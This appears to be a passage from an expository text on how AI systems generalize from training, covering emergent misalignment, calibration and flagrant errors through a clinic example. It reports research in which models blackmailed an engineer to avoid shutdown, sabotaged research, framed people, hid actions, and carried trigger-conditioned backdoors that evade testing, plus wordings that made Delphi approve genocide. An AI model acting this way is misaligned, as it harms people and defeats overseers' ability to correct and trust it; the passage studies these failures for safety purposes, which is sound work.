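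The Deep Value Benchmark gave models their examples in a prompt, which left their weights unchanged. Developers can also *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on new examples. An experiment first reported in 2025 found that fine-tuning a model on a single bad habit can change much more of its behavior than that habit.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant answered a request for help with code that had a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave disturbing answers on other subjects, an effect the researchers call *emergent misalignment*. For example, it claimed that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave illegal advice. On a selected set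 of questions unrelated to coding, 20% of its answers were of this kind, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

One control experiment used the same flawed code, but the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. This training did not have the broad effect, so the code itself can't have caused it. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intention behind the answers explains the difference. Supplying a flaw for a lesson isn't malicious, unlike slipping one into the work of someone who trusts you.

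OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) supports this explanation. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into patterns, many of which people can interpret. One pattern became much more active after training on bad answers. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as a war criminal and a villain in a story. Adding this pattern to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activity made such answers less frequent. Further training a misaligned model on just 120 examples of secure code reduced its measured misalignment to zero.

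OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some patterns other than the "villain" one became *less* active in the misaligned models, and that restoring some of these could also realign them.

A model learns the general rule even though it could fit the training examples by behaving badly only in the narrow area they cover. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work on why this happens by Anna Soligo and colleagues, who found that a network reaches the general solution much more easily than the narrow one. Soligo's group could get a narrow version only by penalizing the network for changing its answers on other subjects. The general version fitted the data with a smaller change to the network's weights, and random disturbances to the weights damaged it less.

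This makes sense if the network already has a pattern for bad characters. It can then learn "answer as a bad character would" by strengthening that pattern. "Answer as a bad character would, but only about medicine" needs the same pattern plus a restriction. The narrow rule is therefore probably more complicated in the terms the network already has, even though it looks simpler to someone thinking about the training data.

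Zhang and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate changed during training, looking for a less harmful alternative. No version fitted the training data equally well and gave clearly better answers on other subjects. This supports Soligo's result, but they tested only one model and one dataset, and a training method that differs more might succeed.

The size principle predicts the opposite result. If a tenth of the requests an assistant receives are about coding, 6,000 examples that are all about coding should favour the narrow rule by a factor of 10⁶⁰⁰⁰. One likely reason they don't is that fine-tuning usually trains a network to predict the answers but not the requests, as Zhang and colleagues did. Both rules predict the answers equally well, and the narrow range of requests makes no difference because the network never had to predict them. A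 person who saw only coding examples would probably take this as a sign that the rule might apply only to coding.

This "broad misalignment" is also uneven. Even the worst of these models answered about half the test questions acceptably. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o to continue number sequences, using data full of numbers with bad associations, such as 666. This model gave the most misaligned answers when questions had the same format as its training examples. It therefore learned partly about character and partly about format, and format is the sort of superficial feature that the Deep Value Benchmark tests.

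Fine-tuning may cause misalignment even without harmful examples. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site. Training on the most downvoted answers produced more misalignment than training on the most upvoted ones, but both produced some. Some of the misalignment may therefore come from further training of any kind, which can weaken the effects of earlier safety training.

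### Training on reasons

We might hope that narrow good examples generalize as easily as bad ones can. Anthropic tested this on its Claude models, which had sometimes behaved badly in scenarios designed to tempt them. In one scenario, an AI system learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and it has information it could use to blackmail him.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce Claude Sonnet 4's misbehaviour in three staged tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant faced similar temptations and behaved well, but its average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used new transcripts in which the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%.

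The difference is easy to understand if learning is treated as choosing between rules. In many of the original transcripts, the assistant ignored the chance to misbehave and got on with its work. That fits "don't blackmail people", but it also fits "keep to the task" and "avoid anything that looks like a trap". When the assistant explains that blackmail would be wrong, the second and third rules fit less well. Similarly, a clerk's note that the staff released the records "because she agreed" would help the clinic's learner choose between rules.

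The best results came from examples that hardly resembled the tests. In them, the user, rather than the assistant, faced an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should act and why. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this material reduced misbehaviour to around 1%, about as much as 85 million tokens of staged temptations did. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated assessment of behaviour. Training on cases like the tests improved test scores but didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, so it mainly made the problem harder to detect.

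These experiments don't completely separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of giving better answers. To make the advice examples, Claude drafted a response and then rewrote it to fit the constitution more closely. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%, even though the first drafts were advice about ethical dilemmas too. The rewritten answers may have contained better reasons, but they may also have been more careful or consistent in other ways.

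Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. In one set of experiments, training on both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations. The researchers think the original model sometimes treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AI systems usually do in fiction. In one test, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

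In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Two models with the same fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on first. The examples fitted both sets of values, as the clinic's rulings fit both A and S, so the documents determined which set a model learned. Designers can therefore use such documents to influence which rule a model learns, but they can't predict that rule from the fine-tuning examples alone.

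A more recent assessment by Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less encouraging. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't supposed to take.

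This is an experienced team's judgment, not a measurement, but it deserves weight because it draws on newer models and on behaviour outside staged tests. It doesn't contradict the experiments. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with older and smaller models, and they say their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations. Their results show that some kinds of training generalize much better than others, but even the best may not generalize well enough.

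### Which biases the experiments reveal

The models in the Deep Value Benchmark mostly followed proxy rules, and the coin-seeking agents made the same kind of mistake. As Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggested for reward models, a designer can often prevent this by including cases in which following the proxy and following the value lead to different choices.

Emergent misalignment is different because the network learns a broader rule than the examples require. This partly resembles how people judge one another. If you discovered that a programmer was secretly putting flaws into clients' code, you would hesitate to take their financial advice, but you wouldn't expect them to praise the Nazis. The network's concept of a bad character seems to come largely from writing, where villains are often bad in every way. If so, the network is projecting a real pattern that is more reliable in stories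 than in life.

This makes the network's bias human-like only in a limited sense. The network uses categories that people created, which is why it can learn so much from a few examples, but it can weigh those categories very differently from people. The people in Nichols's experiments kept close to their examples unless they had evidence from other rules, while fine-tuned models went far beyond theirs. This comparison is rough because the people and models did different tasks. Similar performance on typical cases wouldn't show that models extend judgments as people do, since capable models still get some questions wrong that people find easy.

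None of the learners spontaneously adopted a gerrymandered rule like G. This is only weak evidence against Arvan's suggestion that such rules are as credible as any others, because the experiments weren't designed to find them.

Networks can learn such rules from data. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code when the user's message contained a particular trigger, and secure code otherwise. The resulting model also gave misaligned answers on unrelated subjects, but only when the trigger was present, so someone who tested it without the trigger would have found almost nothing wrong.

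## Calibration and what it leaves open

Developers can rarely read off which rule a network has learned, but they can compare its probabilities with people's verdicts. If the clinic's assistant gives 200 requests a 70% chance of approval, the staff should approve about 140 of them. A learner is *calibrated* if this works at every probability it uses. Let f(x) be the probability that the learner gives to approval in case x, and let Y be 1 if people approve and 0 if they refuse. Calibration then means that, for every p the learner uses:

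P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p

Calibration is a condition on averages, so it is easier to meet than it sounds. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, reports that experienced weather forecasters are calibrated on the whole, but adds that a forecaster could also be calibrated by announcing the long-run frequency of rain every day.

*Accuracy* is how often the verdict that the learner considers more probable is the right one. *Discrimination* is how well the learner's probabilities separate the cases people approve from those they refuse. Suppose people approve 500 of 1,000 requests:

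| What the learner does | Calibrated? | Accuracy | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every request 50% | yes | 50% | none |
| Gives 60% to the 500 that people approve and 40% to the rest | no | 100% | perfect |
| Gives 80% to 500 requests, of which people approve 400, and 20% to the rest, of which they approve 100 | yes | 80% | fairly good |

A learner can also be calibrated, and as accurate as possible, while giving the wrong probability for every kind of case, as Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) describe in *Beyond calibration*. Suppose a learner predicts a 70% chance of approval for two equally common kinds of request, and people approve 60% of one kind and 80% of the other. The learner is calibrated, because people approve 70% overall. It can't improve its accuracy, because "approve" is the better guess for both kinds, but its probability is off by 10 points for each.

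### Ten thousand requests

The same thing can happen with much larger errors. Suppose the clinic later receives more requests, all with signed forms. Its learner goes by the form, as Rule S does, and doesn't represent sedation. It gives 10,000 of these requests a 99% probability of approval. The staff, who know which patients were sedated, approve 9,900 and refuse 100, all with forms that the patients had signed under sedation.

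| Kind of request | Number | Learner's probability of approval | Share that people approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed while alert | 9,900 | 99% | 100% |
| Signed under sedation | 100 | 99% | 0% |
| All | 10,000 | 99% | 99% |

The learner is perfectly calibrated at 99% but wrong every time about sedated patients. Its confidence is one percentage point too low on 9,900 requests and 99 points too high on the other 100, so the errors cancel.

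The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the learner's probabilities and the verdicts, is a stricter measure than calibration. Here it is (9,900 × 0.01² + 100 × 0.99²) / 10,000 = 0.0099, which looks excellent. Perez-Lebel and colleagues explain that the score combines miscalibration, *grouping loss* (giving the same probability to cases whose true probabilities differ), and chance that nobody could have predicted. At this clinic, all of the loss is grouping loss.

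If a second clinic's staff refused 1% of signed requests at random, the same learner would again have a Brier score of 0.0099, but all of it would come from chance, and no learner could do better. The two clinics produce identical lists of probabilities and verdicts, so no statistic that uses only those lists can distinguish them. To tell them apart, someone has to check whether the 100 refusals have anything in common.

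If 99% of signed requests deserve approval and nothing else in the file helps, the learner is right, given the information it has, to put the probability that a signed request deserves approval at 99%.

Calibration also depends on whose verdicts we use. If the reviewers had seen only the files and approved all 10,000 requests, like the reviewers at the second clinic who mistook signatures for agreement, a calibration check would have shown that the learner was slightly too cautious. Correcting this would have made the learner even more confident about the sedated patients.

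### When the mix changes

The 99% figure depends on the mix of requests as much as on consent. If a share s of the requests come from sedated patients, people approve a share 1 − s. They approve 99% of requests when 1% come from sedated patients, 90% when 10% do, and 50% when half do. In all three cases, the learner gives every request a 99% chance of approval.

Circumstances could easily change this much. For example, the clinic might open a surgical wing where clerks collect signatures in the recovery room. The staff's standards and the learner would stay the same, but the learner's probabilities would no longer match the verdicts.

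The mix can also change because somebody profits from changing it. Suppose a firm that buys medical records notices that the assistant releases them whenever there is a signed form, and that drowsy patients sign most readily. If the firm brings in another 9,800 forms from sedated patients, there will be 9,900 requests of each kind, and people will approve only half of the total.

Choosing cases by their scores doesn't always do this kind of damage. If all 10,000 requests have a score of exactly 99%, picking the highest-scoring ones amounts to picking at random, and people still approve 99% of them. More generally, if a learner is exactly calibrated at every score, and we choose by score alone among independent cases from the same source, its scores on the chosen cases will be calibrated too.

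In practice, though, researchers check calibration in bins, such as all the scores from 98% to 100%. Suppose forms signed under sedation tend to be neater, because a nurse fills them in, and the learner scores them 99.5% and the others 99%. The average score is then 99.005%, and people approve 99% of the requests, so the bin looks almost perfectly calibrated. But picking the top-scoring request favors the errors, as in the earlier example of choosing among many options. If someone repeatedly takes the top request from a random batch of 69, about half of the chosen requests will have been signed under sedation.

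Training a chatbot to earn high scores changes the mix in both ways, because it favours high-scoring responses and leads the chatbot to write new ones. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that after a language model was rewarded for sycophancy, its accuracy on four-option questions stayed at about 55% and its average calibration error at about ten percentage points, but the gap between confidence and accuracy grew in its worst bin. The damage was modest, and much of the error was easy to repair, since a correction fitted afterwards reduced the average error from 10.7 points to 4.2. But such a correction needs verdicts from the new mix, which a clinic gets only after people have reviewed some of the new requests.

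### Dawid's theorem

Dawid proved that an ideal Bayesian learner can't doubt its own calibration, even if it knows that the mix of cases changes. The theorem concerns a *coherent* forecaster, whose probabilities obey the laws of probability and who updates them by Bayes' rule. Each day the forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day, then finds out whether it rained.

A tester chooses some of the days for a check. The tester can use any method that relies only on what the forecaster already knew when making the forecast. For instance, the tester might choose Mondays, days that follow a rainy day, or days with a forecast close to 30%. If the number of chosen days grows without limit, the forecaster must be certain that:

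(average forecast on the chosen days) − (share of the chosen days with rain) → 0

"Certain" here means that the forecaster gives this probability 1. The proof relies on each forecast already taking account of everything the forecaster knows. Whatever the past errors were, the forecaster therefore expects the error on the next chosen day to be zero on average. These errors should then average out in the long run, much as heads and tails do for a fair coin.

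Dawid found this result disturbing. Suppose that for years it has rained on half of the days to which a forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain. It seems sensible for the forecaster to start treating "30%" as 50%. But a coherent forecaster has already taken those years into account in today's 30%, so adjusting it again would be incoherent. Dawid concluded that a reasonable forecaster should be prepared to be incoherent, and to revise or replace a set of beliefs that keeps failing. This would be unnecessary if some set of beliefs could correct itself for every possible check, but Dawid doubted that one existed, and Oakes (1985) proved that none does.

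The statistician Joseph Kadane, commenting on Dawid's article, thought the result less alarming. Coherence is a very mild requirement. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, but will probably be proved wrong within a week. Under the theorem, such a person must expect to be well calibrated, but the rest of us need not expect the same of them.

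The theorem also depends on feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that coherent people who don't learn the outcomes of their earlier predictions don't have to expect to be calibrated unless further conditions hold. An assistant that releases records is in this position if no one reviews its decisions.

Whether a forecaster will *in fact* be calibrated depends on the starting beliefs. Dawid shows that, under fairly weak conditions, it will be if the true pattern is among those it considers possible. Otherwise there is no such guarantee. Suppose it rains on half of all days, but on 80% of the days that follow a rainy day and 20% of those that follow a dry one. A forecaster who assumes that each day is independent of the last will use Laplace's rule of succession:

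P(rain tomorrow) = (rainy days so far + 1) / (days so far + 2)

The forecasts settle near 50%, and it rains on half of all days, so the forecaster passes an ordinary calibration check. But on days after rain, the forecaster gives 50% and it rains 80% of the time. The forecaster knows that it rained yesterday, but none of the patterns under consideration uses that fact.

A learner at the clinic could fail in the same way even if every file stated whether the patient was sedated. Suppose all the rules it considers give signed forms the same chance of approval, whoever signed them. After the 10,000 requests, it gives the next sedated patient's request a 9,901/10,002 probability of approval, or about 99%, although people have refused all 100 earlier requests of that kind. It must also be certain that its probabilities for sedated patients will be right in the long run.

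If half of all later requests come from sedated patients, the model's predicted probabilities of approval will slowly fall toward 50%. It will eventually be calibrated again, but it will assign 50% both to requests that people always approve and to requests that they always refuse.

If the files don't mention sedation, the theorem doesn't apply to the sedated patients as a group, because a tester who picked them out would be using information the learner never had.

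### Multicalibration

High average performance can hide large differences between groups of people. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* mentions a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who tested commercial systems that classified faces by gender. Several had error rates of 1% on white men but up to 34% on black women.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed a stronger standard for such cases. A learner is *multicalibrated* for a collection of groups if it is calibrated to within a small margin in every group. The groups can overlap, so the same patient might count as sedated, as over 60 and as a surgical patient.

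They also give a procedure for achieving this, which can start from any set of probabilities. It finds a group, and a score within that group, where the average probability differs noticeably from the share of approvals. It then moves those probabilities to match, and repeats until no such group is left. At the clinic, the procedure would find that people approve none of the sedated patients' requests that have a score of 99%, and would lower those scores to zero. The scores of the remaining 9,900 requests would then be slightly below their approval rate, so it would raise them to 100%.

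The corrections must eventually end, because each one makes the probabilities more accurate overall. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration causes almost no loss of accuracy, and that if it changes a learner's probabilities a lot, the new ones are more accurate.

It is hard to choose which groups to require calibration on. The 10,000 requests have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ subsets, and being calibrated on all of them would mean being right about every request, which no learner can achieve from a sample. It would also be unfair to require calibration on some groups, such as "requests that people turned out to refuse". Every learner that is less than certain does badly on that group, but nobody could have identified it beforehand.

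Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with two cities. A forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and 20% in the other. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The mayor of the wetter city complains that its two sunny days received much gloomier forecasts than the other city's sunny days. But when the forecaster made the predictions, nothing distinguished the days that would turn out sunny from the others.

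They include only groups that are large enough and that a short computation can pick out from the recorded data, such as any combination of up to four attributes. This excludes a random subset, which has no description much shorter than a list of its members. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 77,520 groups defined by exactly four attributes, which a computer can easily handle.

But description length depends on the vocabulary, as it did when we compared Rules A and G, so the vocabulary also affects which groups fit within the limit. If the clinic's files have a box for "sedated", describing the sedated patients takes one attribute. If the files list only drugs, doses and times, the description might be "midazolam within six hours of signing, or propofol within two hours, or…", with exceptions for small doses. That could easily exceed the limit, and the learner would then count as multicalibrated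 while being wrong about every sedated patient.

Goodman's trick also works on groups. Call a request "sedalert" if the clinic decides it before 2030 and the patient signed under sedation, or decides it later and the patient signed while alert. Until 2030, the sedalert requests are exactly the sedated ones, so any check gives the same result for both groups. But if the learner corrects its scores by lowering them for sedalert requests, in 2030 it will start refusing alert patients and releasing sedated patients' records. We would correct the scores for "sedated" instead, but this relies on our knowing which grouping to project.

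Multicalibration can't help with a group that has no members in the data. In the clinic's original 1,000 rulings, nobody signed under sedation, so there were no such cases to check. Small groups are also difficult. The theoretical bound on the number of verdicts the method needs grows by a factor of about 32 when the smallest group becomes ten times rarer.

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) shows how much the choice of groups can matter. The researchers estimated how likely a small language model's answers were to be correct, and multicalibrated the estimates by topic. Among answers about computer security with an estimate of 70–80%, the average estimate was 76.1%, and 74.7% of the answers were correct. They then split these answers by whether the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers.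 When it did, only 50.0% were correct, compared with 90.6% of the others. These figures come from fewer than a hundred answers, but the pattern was general. Adding groups based on the reasoning reduced the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four sets of questions.

Fedorova and colleagues distinguish two reasons for including a group. The first is that people care about having reliable estimates for it. We may want to include medicine, for example, because mistakes could harm people, whether or not the learner's errors differ there. The second is that errors cluster in the group, as they did in the answers with hesitant reasoning. Both reasons apply to sedated patients, but someone has to think of that group or have some way to find it.

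Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, tried to find such groups automatically. Their method arranges cases so that those with similar errors lie close together, then looks for regions where the model is consistently overconfident or underconfident. They applied it to 12 language models on four datasets, including one where the models had to predict which chatbot response a person preferred. For one model they examined closely, these predictions looked only moderately miscalibrated overall, but the method found regions with much larger errors in opposite directions. The dataset's division into "helpful" and "harmless" examples hadn't revealed these regions.

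In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, the worst-calibrated region had a calibration error at least six percentage points above the overall error. On average, that region contained 41% of the test cases.

Searching for the groups is better than having to guess them. But the search starts from the language model's internal representation of each case. If that representation doesn't distinguish sedated patients from alert ones, no rearrangement will group the sedated ones together. The method also needs verdicts on similar cases, so it can find a neglected kind of case but not one absent from the data.

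### Measured calibration

The usual summary of calibration is the *expected calibration error*. Researchers sort the predictions into bins, find the gap in each bin between the average probability and the share that came true, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins.

Training can greatly reduce this error on familiar tests. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an error of 26.7% for an ordinary language model judging chatbot responses, 10.6% for a version trained to assign probabilities to different levels of quality, and 5.2% after a further kind of training. Accuracy rose from 70% to 91%.

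*RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models, also counts confident mistakes. In its framework, a reward model gives each response a range of plausible scores, and it is confident when the ranges for two responses don't overlap. A common way to get these ranges is to train several models from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. This could expose the clinic's original problem, because some models might learn to go by agreement and others by the form. It wouldn't help if none of them represented anything that distinguishes a sedated patient, because they would all make the same mistake. In the experiments, a reward model's size and starting point mattered most.

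Reward models can do much worse when the mix changes. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, tested a range of them on RewardBench, a standard test, and on the hard part of RM-Bench, which checks whether a model can ignore superficial cues such as length and style. The figures show how often each model picked the better of two responses:

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
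| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 94.3% | 42.1% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 93.9% | 47.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1% | 49.3% |
| InternLM2-20B | 90.2% | 62.8% |
| WildReward-8B | 86.0% | 69.7% |

These accuracy results imply that three of the models were overconfident on average on the hard test, however well calibrated they were elsewhere. A model that picks the more probable of two responses gives its choice a probability of at least 50%, but these three were right less than half the time.

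WildReward-8B, which did best on the hard test, learned from users' reactions in real conversations instead of from paired comparisons. Peng and colleagues also found that it was well calibrated, but they used half of a test set to convert its scores into probabilities and the other half to check them. Both halves had the same mix of cases, so the result doesn't show whether the model would stay calibrated on a different mix.

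Studies of how language models rate their own answers support the same conclusion. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on mathematics problems to improve its confidence estimates before and after it reasons. The improvement carried over to tests of science and general knowledge, but gaps remained, and the paper says that calibration on unfamiliar material is still difficult. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) examined models that estimate whether a partial solution to a mathematics problem will succeed. These models overestimated weaker problem-solvers' chances, and several standard corrections worked poorly on unfamiliar competition problems. According to *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), LLaMA 3 was calibrated in English but not in other languages, whereas Aya, a model designed for many languages, was overconfident in all of them.

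Most of the models in these studies are far smaller than the best current ones, which may well be better calibrated overall. It isn't clear that their calibration will also be more even across regions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that calibration varied more across regions in the larger models of several families, and they suggest that abilities may improve faster in some areas than in others.

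*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that calibration should become a main goal of training, because many failures that researchers study separately are forms of miscalibration. In one of its examples, GPT-4o may answer 7 more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10. The paper defines miscalibration broadly, as a systematic mismatch between a model's confidence and reality, and acknowledges that existing measures are increasingly inadequate. The argument is persuasive, and on this definition the clinic's learner is miscalibrated about sedated patients, even though the expected calibration error for its 10,000 requests is zero.

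## What makes an error flagrant

The clinic's learner was well calibrated, but it also gave a 99% chance of approval to releases that any nurse on the ward would have stopped. An error of this kind is *flagrant*. It has three marks:

- *agreement*: nearly all competent judges would call the verdict wrong;
- *speed*: they would see this almost at once, without research or a long argument;
- *confidence*: the learner gave its verdict a high probability.

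A competent judge is someone who understands the question and knows the ordinary facts of the case, such as that the patient was sedated. The learner may lack those facts, which would explain its error without making it less flagrant. The marks have no sharp thresholds. A clinic could ask whether 19 out of 20 staff would object within a minute to a verdict the learner gave with at least 95% confidence, but slightly different numbers would work as well.

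How flagrant an error is differs from how much harm it does, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the assistant gives researchers the records of 50,000 patients after deleting their names. Months later, a statistician shows that birth dates, postcodes and rare diagnoses identify hundreds of them. Releasing these records does far more harm than wrongly releasing one scan, but the staff would probably have allowed it too. A flagrant error can also do little harm. If the assistant refuses to give a patient her own vaccination record because she signed in green ink, she loses a day at most, but everyone can see that the refusal is absurd.

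How rare an error is also doesn't determine whether it is flagrant. Perhaps once in ten years, two patients with the same name and date of birth attend the clinic, and the assistant sends out the wrong patient's scans. That error is rare but not flagrant, because a careful clerk might make it too. Flagrant errors can be common, as they would be if half of all forms came from the recovery room.

Some verdicts are merely disputed. Before he died, a man told his doctor never to share the result of his genetic test. His daughter now asks for it because it bears on her risk of cancer. If the staff are evenly split on whether to share it, half of them will call the assistant's verdict wrong, whatever it is.

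| Case | Judges agree it is wrong | They see it quickly | Learner is confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release on a form signed under sedation, at 99% | yes | yes | yes |
| Refusal because of green ink, at 99% | yes | yes | yes |
| Release of 50,000 records without names, at 99% | yes, once someone shows them | no | yes |
| Scans of a patient with the same name, at 99% | yes, once they check | no | yes |
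| Release of the dead man's test result, at 99% | no | no | yes |
| Release on a form signed under sedation, at 55% | yes | yes | no |

### Why people notice

The clinic's first 1,000 rulings couldn't show that it matters whether a patient is awake, because every patient was awake. A nurse already knows that it matters, along with much else about drugs, sleep and people who take advantage of others.

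She also had an upbringing and training similar to those of the people who made the earlier rulings, so a sedated patient reminds all of them of someone asleep, not of other patients with complete paperwork. In effect, she already has the standard of similarity that produced the record, whereas the learner has to reconstruct it from the verdicts. This helps explain why people see flagrant errors quickly and agree about them.

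The twenty judges' shared upbringing also limits what their agreement can prove. Their agreement is excellent evidence of what the staff would approve if asked, but weaker evidence of what is good, because a mistake they all learned as children would show up in all twenty verdicts.

### Delphi

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI put a moral-judgment system called Delphi online. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a language model on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations from crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online). Delphi matched people's judgments on 92.8% of new examples from the same collection, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. It also handled many changes of context well, judging that killing a bear is wrong, killing one to save a child is okay, and killing one to please a child is wrong.

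The public sent Delphi over four million queries and soon found wordings that made it give wrong answers. It condemned genocide, but GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong* reports that it approved if the user added "if it makes everybody happy". According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, it also condemned drunk driving but accepted "having a few beers while driving because it hurts no-one". GeekWire puts its agreement with people at a little over 80% in public use. Part of that drop must come from the mix of questions, since many users were trying to make it fail.

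In the peer-reviewed account, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that Delphi "sometimes makes mistakes that humans rarely make", and give the example of genocide that creates jobs. They add that such trade-offs were under-represented in the training data. That makes sense, because people judging everyday situations have no occasion to mention that new jobs can't excuse genocide. The training data presumably included many acts that were judged better because they made someone happy or gave someone work, and Delphi extended the pattern.

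Jiang and colleagues tried to repair this by combining Delphi's verdicts on a situation, its parts and its paraphrases with hand-written principles such as "do not kill". A program then searched for the verdict that left the fewest contradictions. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on morally charged queries that had caused trouble in public but fell by 2.0% on the ordinary test, so a developer who looked only at the ordinary test would have rejected the repair.

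Delphi's worst answers clearly have the first two marks of a flagrant error. The third is uncertain, because users saw verdicts without probabilities.

Later language models have shown the opposite weakness. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that four models, including GPT-4o-mini, gave ratings close to people's on 30 familiar moral scenarios. The researchers then changed a few words in ways that reversed the moral point. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of *rightfully* convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, but the models largely rated the two campaigns as equally moral. Both these models and Delphi, whose verdicts changed when they should have stayed the same, seem to have followed the wording more than what made the act right or wrong.

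These models are already old, and newer ones do much better. The computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff told Scientific American that language models' moral reasoning is "way better" than the average person's. But a model that makes fewer flagrant errors may not make fewer errors of other kinds. The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote of Delphi, in an article that Low (2021) reposted as *How Well Can AI Reflect Human Ethics?*, that once people can no longer spot a system's errors, any that remain will be much harder to notice.

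### Humanity's First Exam

Moral questions are an awkward test because people can dispute the answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using 544 elementary questions with definite answers, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. One selection rule, "Shock Value", required that a wrong answer from a leading model look absurd. Another required that at least three out of four people had solved the question's original version, which typically took about a minute. Together, these rules come close to the first two marks of a flagrant error.

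The questions form 136 families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. A model counted as consistent on a family only if it answered all four variants correctly four times each. Those five models were consistent on 85.8% of the families on average.

If each answer independently had a 97% chance of being right, 16 answers in a row would all be right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The measured figure is much higher because the failures cluster on particular questions. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right at least once in four tries on 97.9% of questions, and right all four times on 97.5%. Its answers to a given question were nearly always all right or all wrong, so asking it again would rarely have exposed a mistake.

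Most wrong answers also came without any stated doubt. Kelly and colleagues used a language model to check the wrong answers for hedging, and found it in 39% of those by Anthropic's models, 14% of those by Google's and 7% of those by OpenAI's. This is only indirect evidence of confidence, because a model can leave out hedging without giving its answer a high probability.

These models fail less often in ordinary use than on the exam, because its writers kept only questions that some model had already answered wrongly. Many of the wrong answers were close, such as a count that was off by one. About three-quarters of them came from misreading pictures, so they are weak evidence about values. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did. When asked about an event that never happened, three out of four people named a real treaty.

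In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. This kind of failure does resemble the clinic's, because the sedated patient's request looks routine except for the one detail that matters.

### Whether models and people fail on the same cases

Two judges can be equally accurate and still fail on different cases. Their overall agreement hardly reveals this. As *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) points out, two judges who are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of cases, even if they never make the same mistake. Researchers therefore use a measure called *error consistency*, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) explains:

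κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose a nurse and the assistant each make 50 errors on the same 1,000 requests. They would agree on 90.5% of the requests by chance alone (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905).

| Requests that both get wrong | Agreement | Error consistency κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | −0.05 |
| 25 | 95% | 0.47 |
| 50 | 100% | 1 |

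In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to image recognition. They distorted pictures in unusual ways, for instance by rebuilding them as mosaics of other pictures, and showed them to 19 people and many vision models. The best models matched or beat the best people. But models that are as accurate as people can still make different mistakes. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) compared models with people on 17 sets of pictures and found that even the best model's errors matched people's much less closely than people's errors matched one another's.

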